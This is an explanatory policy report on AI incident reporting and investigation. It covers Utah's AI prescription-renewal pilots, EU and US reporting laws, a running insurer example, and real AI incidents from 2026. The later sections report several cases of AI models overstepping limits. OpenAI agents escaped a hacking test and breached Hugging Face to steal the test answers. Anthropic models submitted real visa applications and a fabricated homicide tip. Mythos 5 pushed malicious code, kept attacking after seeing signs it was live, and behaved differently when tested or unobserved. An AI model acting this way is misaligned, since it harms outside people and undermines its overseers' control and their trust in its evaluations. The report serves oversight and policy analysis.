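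Incident reports are bad at detecting that kind of harm. A patient whose blood pressure has slowly risen on an old dose gets the prescribed tablets on time and has no reason to complain. If she has a stroke two years later, nobody may connect it with the renewals. The objection also applies to phase one, since a physician who approves the AI's summary has not examined the patient.

The Board also complained that the state had not consulted it, and said it learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it started. Under the agreement, the Board's only role was to receive the performance results.

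The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Reviewers analysed each disagreement and scored its risk by an established method. The pilot would enter phase two only after the AI had shown consistent safety, and a clinician would still review each case soon after the prescription went out. On this view, suspension would have stopped a supervised trial before it could answer the Board's question about safety.

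The Office's case is stronger still if the AI is compared with ordinary care. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and interactions every time may be more careful than the process it replaces. Delay is also dangerous for someone who has run out of heart medicine, and all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and the pilot has not been shown to prevent any of those deaths.

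The Office's reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger in April. It is less convincing on what should happen later, because phase two removes approval before release, the safeguard the Office emphasises most.

The Office kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the Board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists, related specialists and students, urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the Board, lists several changes to the pilot, including better access to health records, clearer terms on liability and outside validation of Doctronic's data. The state has also removed two drugs from the pilot's drug list, a headache remedy containing butalbital and the heart-rhythm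 drug flecainide.

### The October 2026 expansion

In October, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne creams to adults. Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions, so no clinician has already chosen the drug for the patient. It can choose only from pre-approved treatments and may not treat severe acne or prescribe tablets. Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. With a 10% sample, 90% of prescriptions would go unreviewed.

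Accounts of Nolla's review schedule differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions for 500 patients daily, after release, and later review a weekly sample. The FAQ describes review by two independent physicians before release, then weekly reviews, then a monthly sample of at least 10%. Waiting a week for review is less risky for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

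Utah has tightened its terms since it signed with Doctronic. To leave the first stage, a pilot like Nolla's needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no case in which the AI failed to stop when a rule required it to. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription before release. Utah's contract with Nolla, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

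Outside evaluators now have a formal role (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. Auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine the companies' decision logs and try to break their safeguards, which addresses the weakness of relying on Doctronic's own physicians. But Nolla's individual records must have identifying details removed before they go to outside auditors, so an auditor who sees only those records can't easily find out whether a patient later went to hospital.

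The Office may also need the help because it has its own shortage of reviewers. In its slides, it asked the Board to assist with about 40 new proposals.

None of these accounts reports a prescription being issued first and reviewed by a physician only afterwards. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its partnership with the state began. The FAQ explains how a medication group could enter phase two but doesn't report that any has. It also says that Doctronic's initial term ends in October 2026 and that any continuation requires a decision by the Office. Nolla had started by early October, but August AI and Expect Fitness had not.

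Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Office maintains that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

### What agreement before release can justify

High agreement in phase one is good evidence that a physician with the same information would usually make the same choice. Doctronic's 91% would miss the marks Utah later set for Legion (98%) and Nolla (95%), and even the generous 97% would miss Legion's. The state might measure agreement differently in each pilot, but it should settle on a definition and a pass mark before anyone sees more results.

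Even if the physicians agreed with the AI in all 250 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3 ÷ n rule, so rare but serious errors could go unnoticed. Perfect agreement also wouldn't show whether the physicians were paying attention. Reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time, and Doctronic's physicians could do the same. The Office could test their attention by planting errors, such as an invented patient whose medicines interact dangerously.

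Removing the prior check may also change how people behave. Patients who want a drug may learn which answers get it renewed, which would make the weaknesses the outside testers found matter more. Pharmacists who know that no physician has seen a renewal may check it more carefully, or they may assume that the state would not have let the AI act alone if it were unsafe. Neither effect can be measured until phase two, when the agreement sensibly adds tracking of how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician.

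Good results in phase one could justify a trial of phase two for drugs where an error corrected within a day does little harm, provided a physician reads every case the next day and can cancel the renewal. For a drug taken for years, such as a cholesterol tablet, next-day review would prevent most of the harm from a wrong renewal. A patient who should have stopped a blood thinner last week could bleed before anyone reads the file, so such drugs should keep review before release for longer. Moving to a monthly sample would also require evidence about patients' health, because agreement between physicians and the AI does not measure how patients fare.

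Doctronic may also change the AI after physicians have reviewed its decisions. The company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians called some of its decisions overly cautious. For every 87 requests that the AI had sent to physicians unnecessarily, there were 193 that physicians agreed needed a closer look. A less cautious AI might approve some of those too. Under the agreement, the count of reviewed cases doesn't restart when Doctronic changes its software.

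## Which errors must be reported to government, and how fast

AI laws almost never require anyone to report an error as small as the insurer paying 240 dollars on a lapsed policy. They apply to grave harm from certain kinds of AI. Most count their deadlines from the day somebody learns of the harm, so an operator that audits slowly can tell the government months after the harm and still comply.

### From an error to a serious incident

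The European Union's AI Act has one of the wider definitions. A serious incident, in the text quoted by DLA Piper (2025), is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
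- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about it.

Even refusing 1,000 valid claims in a day might not be a serious incident. Customers would lose $240,000 in total, but each would lose only $240, and the insurer could pay them later. The factors in the EU's draft guidance, as Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises it, include how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. But if the AI refused women's claims more often than men's, the refusals could breach equality law even though each sum was small.

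Whether an error must be reported depends as much on the type of system as on the harm. The EU's main reporting duty covers only "high-risk" AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not settling insurance claims for phones. California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. An insurer that used a small, freely available model to process claims would have no duty under either state's law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that thresholds based on training calculations cannot account for AI agents, and would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

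Other rules fill some of the gap. If the insurer emails a medical letter to the wrong person, EU privacy law generally requires it to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours, whether a person or an AI made the mistake. A regulator can also write a reporting duty into a licence, as Utah did when it gave Nolla 24 hours to report a severe adverse event.

### Records and reports under EU law

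The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that buys its AI is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems run. It doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an audit can easily come later than that. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months, when a company that deleted its logs at six months would no longer have had any record of it.

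A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. Article 73 then requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident happened. The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so it cannot withhold the report because its investigation is unfinished.

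When the European Commission published its draft guidance, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but that chapter defines which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little effect before those dates.

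Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

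### Who reports what, to whom and by when

Apart from a federal order on crashes, the main US reporting duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Both set a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, and use essentially the same definition of an incident.

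The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. The version in force from June 2025 covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, must be reported within five days. For fully self-driving vehicles, crashes with lesser damage go into a monthly report.

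| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | When the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | European AI Office | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the voluntary code) | Under the code, when the provider learns its model was involved |
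| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor's office describes it |
| NHTSA crash order | Named vehicle makers and operators | Crashes with automation in use | NHTSA | 5 days if serious, monthly if minor | When the company receives notice from any source |

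California also gives developers 24 hours to alert an authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. O'Melveny notes that large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### When the clock starts

A short legal deadline does little if finding the error takes months. The government's total wait is

days to find the error + days to recognise it as reportable + the legal deadline.

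If the insurer's auditor finds a serious fault after nine days and recognises it at once, the report is due by day 24 under a 15-day deadline and by day 12 under a three-day deadline. If the auditor takes 72 days to find the fault, the report is due by day 87 or day 75. Reading the log sooner would save 63 days in this example, while the shorter deadline would save 12.

SB 53 as enacted sets the reporting deadline at 15 days from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as 15 days from the incident itself. Counting from the incident would give developers a strong reason to read their logs quickly, but an honest developer could miss the deadline through bad luck.

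A developer may also learn of an error only when someone else reports it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran, so Google depended on the laboratory to notice and tell it. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover everyone in the supply chain, because the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers.

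NHTSA's approach leaves less room for delay. A company has notice as soon as it receives information about a crash, even from a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. An insurance regulator could copy this, so that the reporting period began when a customer complained about a wrongly cancelled policy, before any auditor had confirmed the error. Some reports would turn out to be mistaken, and the insurer could withdraw them.

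The rule still fails when nobody complains about an error, so the regulator also needs to set a deadline for the audit itself. It could require the insurer to read its sample within a day, for example, and to record each time an auditor opens an entry. If those records go into the tamper-evident log, the insurer can't later claim that it discovered the fault more recently than it did.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the thresholds

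In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part, in effect to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Until then, OpenAI could hardly have reported its models' part in the attack.

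At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over 1 billion dollars of damage
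- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no report put the damage near a billion dollars. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which is arguable because a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. But somebody would still have to show that the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI escape so far has clearly met the state laws' definition.

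The law's supporters found this unsatisfactory. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto a tougher bill two years earlier (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

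In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the hack arguably falls outside the Act's definition, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the definition does cover this incident but warns that the Act may not cover future ones.

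The Commission's guidance supports reporting because it classifies serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Neither document is binding, and a court could hold that a breach must cause serious harm to qualify. A developer in doubt risks little by reporting, since the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report can still attract attention, as when the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

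Both regimes therefore missed, or may have missed, an event that nearly everyone involved thought governments should know about. Under both, reporting depends on the harm an incident did, but the escape mattered mainly because the same failure of control could have done much more harm elsewhere.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites during tests. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

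Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned example tasks to carry out on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it invented a sighting and submitted it through the tip form. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions but not form submissions, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

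| Unintended action | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | Early October |

The runs involved ordinary web tasks, while Anthropic's July search had covered cybersecurity tests. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the false tip sat in the company's test logs for 72 days before anyone there noticed it. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Even if Anthropic had phoned them within an hour of finding the tip, they would still have waited more than ten weeks.

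None of this appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was close. Anthropic still reported it to the State Department on 8 October and to the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, the next day. It also published a report and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

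The task force responded the same day by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as the task force's first "action", prompted by the visa applications.

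The statement set no threshold for reporting, so read literally, it could cover any incident involving any model, including a chatbot's wrong answer about a visa. Companies also can't tell whether "immediately" is counted from the incident or from when they understand it. The statement set no penalty either, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official the task force chose to design a reporting process, has threatened export controls against laboratories that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

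A few days later, three federal agencies gave a more precise definition in voluntary guidance on training and testing advanced AI agents. As Hoefer describes the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. An attack by an outsider who tricks the agent is a different kind of event.

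The visa applications and the escape to Hugging Face look like control incidents. The insurer's misread expiry dates do not, because the AI stayed within its limits but got the answer wrong. An operator that reported only control incidents would leave out most of the errors a delayed audit is meant to find.

### The cost of waiting, and of leaving things out

Companies often delay reporting an incident because they want to understand it first. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

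A prompt report can cause worse trouble if it omits something the company already knows. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over.

Cruise filed its first report with NHTSA the next day, on time, and a fuller one within ten days. Neither mentioned the dragging. The vehicle had recorded it, and a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met California's vehicle regulator the day after the crash. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to show the full video but did not describe the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The review blamed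 poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

A California regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it thought the company had withheld information. Cruise then stopped its driverless fleet across the country, and its chief executive resigned. The company paid 112,500 dollars to settle with a second California regulator and 1.5 million to NHTSA. To resolve a criminal case, it admitted giving the federal government a false report and paid another 500,000. These penalties totaled about 2.1 million dollars, which is small compared with the more than 10 billion General Motors had put into the business before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The crash itself and the cost of the technology also contributed to that decision, so the bad reports don't explain the whole loss.

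Cruise had the evidence but chose what to pass on, so its log was not the problem. A regulator can reduce the risk of selective reporting by asking for the written summary and the raw log entries from a minute before the incident to several minutes after it. If the regulator already holds checkpoints of the log, it can confirm that the company has not cut off the end. The first report can then be short and contain many unknowns, as long as the company labels them.

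### Should operators report every error?

Supporters of wide reporting want governments to see patterns that no single operator can. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of the reporting duty. An insurer that finds misread expiry dates will probably look for a fault in its own set-up. But if six insurers report the same mistake in the same week, the regulator can guess that a supplier's update caused it and warn the supplier's other customers.

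The events of 2026 support this argument, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records in July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government testers and the AI firms themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

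Trivial reports could overwhelm regulators, though the insurer would report only a small fraction of its errors. Suppose it makes ten errors a day, its auditors read 10% of claims, and they catch 80% of the errors they read. It would then report about 0.8 errors a day, or 292 a year. Two hundred similar insurers would send about 58,000 reports a year. At an hour each, these would occupy 28 officials full-time, which is a lot for one regulator but not absurd. Reports of a serious fault could still get lost among the trivial ones, and officials would spend most of their time on errors in cracked-phone claims.

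A worse problem is that companies have an incentive not to look for errors. If the insurer's auditors read every claim instead of a tenth, its reports would rise from 292 to 2,920 a year. After paying for the extra audits, it would look ten times worse than a competitor with the same error rate that still audited a tenth. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they call for systems that make reports cheaper to file. For small errors, the regulator could ask for rates instead of counts, along with the sample size and the share of planted errors that auditors caught. Reading more claims would then make the insurer's figures more reliable without making them look worse.

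Legal risk also discourages candor. Hoefer points out that a useful report may state what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which are the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. GovAI recommends testing a "safe harbor", which protects companies from some of the consequences if they report early and honestly. In November, the White House task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith (Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026)). The advice was meant for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, so it would help a victim like Hugging Face more than a developer whose own model escaped.

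Aviation has long had a safe harbor for reporting mistakes. US pilots can report them to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't penalize an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI safe harbor would need similar limits, or an operator could knowingly take a risk and then avoid a penalty by reporting it quickly.

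### Tiers and near misses

A regulator can require something between reports of every error and reports of disasters only. NHTSA separates serious crashes from minor ones, and Doctronic sends Utah monthly totals as well as reports of harm. Researchers have proposed many other designs, some of them contradictory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive analysis of which designs suit which circumstances, so any set of deadlines is partly guesswork.

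A reporting system needs a separate category for near misses. The federal guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. GovAI would make reporting near misses mandatory, including those during training, testing and internal use. Hoefer's reason is that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure.

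The definition of a near miss has to exclude routine blocks, such as when a release gate wrongly stops 120 harmless claims a day. If the gate stops an update from cancelling 5,000 valid home policies, that counts as one near miss, and other insurers should hear about it. Operators that rely on delayed audit will have fewer near misses to report. Their nearest equivalent is a fault that an auditor finds while the harm is still small.

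An insurance regulator might set these tiers:

| Event | When the insurer reports | What it sends first |
|---|---|---|
| A fault is still cancelling valid home policies | Within 24 hours of the first credible sign | A short notice that lists what is unknown, with the log entries |
| A fault refused 1,000 valid claims, and the insurer has stopped it | Within 72 hours | The number of customers, the likely cause and a plan to pay them |
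| A gate or alarm stopped a fault that could have done serious harm | Within 15 days | A near-miss report that the regulator can share without names |
| The AI made an isolated payment of 240 dollars in error | Monthly | The error rate, sample size and auditors' catch rate |

The reporting deadline for the top tier runs from the first credible sign of an error, so that the insurer can't delay reporting by investigating. Reports in the bottom tier don't need to describe individual errors, because the entries stay in the log and the regulator can ask for any of them.

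An insurer will be tempted to put events in too low a tier, just as it will be tempted to call outputs reversible. The regulator can check by sampling a few of the errors that the insurer reported only as totals each month and reading their full records. If a payment error reported as isolated has the same cause as 400 others, the insurer should have reported the fault weeks earlier.

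## Who investigates, and what happens to the system meanwhile

After reporting a fault, the insurer has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence of its cause. Take the update that led its AI to refuse 1,000 valid claims a day, or 9,000 before an auditor noticed. Suppose the update came from a supplier and made the AI read dates month first. If a policy runs to 3 November, written 03/11, the AI reads the end date as 11 March and refuses a valid claim in July.

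### Stopping the fault without losing the evidence

Before repairing anything, the insurer should copy the faulty version of the AI, its settings, the policy database as it stood, and the log. If the supplier hosts the AI, it might replace the faulty version overnight, so the insurer must ask the supplier to keep a copy. The insurer should also suspend routine deletion and send the regulator a hash of each file.

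Stopping the AI altogether would leave adjusters with 10,000 claims a day, which would take about 42 people at two minutes each. If the insurer sent them only the refusals for lapsed cover, about 1,100 a day while the fault lasts, five people could manage. But swapped dates also cause wrong payments, because a policy that ended on 10 May (10/05) looks valid until 5 October. To catch both kinds of error, adjusters would have to read every claim on a policy whose end date could be read either way. That is about 36% of claims and would take 15 people.

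On the first day, nobody knows that dates are the problem, so the insurer should stop all automatic decisions or go back to the previous version of the AI if it still has one. It should then narrow the stop as it learns more.

Once the insurer suspects the dates, software can check all 90,000 claims since the update by comparing the end date in the policy database with the date the AI read. This works only if the recorder logged the date the AI read as well as its decision. The insurer should run the same comparison on older claims, in case the fault began before the update.

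The insurer should pay the 9,000 customers without waiting for an explanation of what went wrong. At 240 dollars each, it owes them about 2.16 million dollars plus interest, and it can pay without asking anyone to claim again. Some will have lost more, for instance by borrowing money to replace a phone, so the insurer's letter should explain how to ask for further compensation.

An incident may harm people other than the obvious victims. In one of the incidents Anthropic found in July, its model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company the model was not targeting.

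### Finding the cause

Air-accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose asking the same questions about robot accidents and using a method called why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link each one to its causes. They test a link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

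In the paper's fictional example, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. A cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week. They later find a lost connection and faulty sensor readings in the robot's log, and conclude that the disinfectant has almost certainly damaged the sensors. The cleaner had not noticed the robot doing anything unusual, so the investigators needed the log to discover the sensor fault and her account to identify a likely cause.

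The staged exoskeleton accident in Bristol was a small practical test of combining logs with interviews. The wearer said the device had stopped responding as he lifted a box. His manager thought he had made a wrong movement because he was upset after a scuffle with a colleague. The log supported the wearer's account, since every value dropped to zero when he fell. But it took interviews to reveal that he had ignored advice to take a break and resumed work without a supervisor.

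The zeros were ambiguous because a broken recorder could also produce them. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The insurer's recorder could write one every minute, so that an auditor could distinguish a quiet night from a broken recorder.

The Bristol investigators also struggled to interpret the data and had no exoskeleton expert on the team. Afterwards, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

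With an AI, investigators can also rerun the decision with one fact changed, as an auditor would to test a recorded reason. The insurer could write "3 November" instead of 03/11 in the refused claims and see whether the AI then approves them. If it does, the date format is a cause. The investigators still have to ask why the fault reached customers. Perhaps nobody tested the update on dates with the day first or set an alarm on the refusal rate.

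Anthropic used this method on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from several points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of what it did.

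Questioning the model was less useful because its answers were inconsistent. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Investigators should therefore keep the exact model and the full transcript so they can test what it says about itself.

### Approving the system again

The insurer should treat the repaired AI as a new system. It can start by running the 9,000 refused claims through it, but a perfect score would show only that this fault is gone. For a while after that, adjusters should approve refusals before release. If the AI normally refuses 100 claims a day for lapsed cover, then after three days without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. After a month without one, it could be as high as 0.1%.

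An operator may want to restart before the investigation ends. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic lifted its pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models at the end of August, while its investigation was still open. Anthropic had introduced new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers to security work. Restarting seems defensible if the tests are now properly cut off from the internet, because isolation would contain the models whatever had caused their behavior. The insurer's AI is not isolated from its customers, so the insurer needs to understand the cause before restarting.

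Test results can also make a repaired system look safer than it is. In Anthropic's replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems.

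A related dispute followed a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, good test results would be weak evidence of how they behave in live use.

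An insurer faces a simpler version of this problem if its supplier tunes the repaired AI to claims it has already seen, so the regulator should keep some test claims secret.

### Duties and powers under EU law

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk, correct the fault and cooperate with the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must inform the authorities before performing "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

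The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't need their consent. It could start retraining the model minutes after notifying them, and this rule would not require it to keep the old version. Pausing the AI or sending its claims to adjusters doesn't raise this problem, because neither changes the system that investigators need to examine.

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that authorities may order measures within seven days of a report. Article 21 lets them obtain the automatic logs that the provider controls by making a reasoned request. If they find that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements, Article 79 lets them order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. These powers would cover the insurer's AI for pricing life insurance once the postponed rules take effect, but not its AI for settling phone claims.

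The Act leaves the investigation to the provider. GovAI criticised this in September 2026, pointing out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Companies had allowed limited, voluntary investigations of some recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. These investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

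GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also have the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of identifying which agent did what. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so. The rule on preserving data seems the most urgent, because investigators cannot replace a deleted model.

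### When the operator investigates itself

An operator can begin investigating within minutes and already has the staff, the model and the log. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It could also rerun its models and examine their internal activity, which an outsider can't do without the same access.

For small faults, the insurer is the only realistic investigator. England's health service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which involve moderate to severe harm or death. Winfield and colleagues note that hospitals and airlines do much of the routine investigation themselves, and that such organisations often have a safety team separate from daily operations. The insurer could likewise keep its investigators separate from the managers who set the payment ceiling.

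However, an operator that investigates itself also chooses which explanation to publish. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped attacking a target after realising it was real, and gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result, but until September the public had only its first account. An insurer could mislead its regulator without lying if it stopped investigating at the first explanation that blamed the supplier.

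### Outside evaluators under contract

A contract can give an outsider the access needed to challenge the operator's account. Anthropic signed one with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed. By early December 2026, METR appears not to have published any conclusions about the incidents, so Anthropic's two accounts can't yet be compared with an independent finding.

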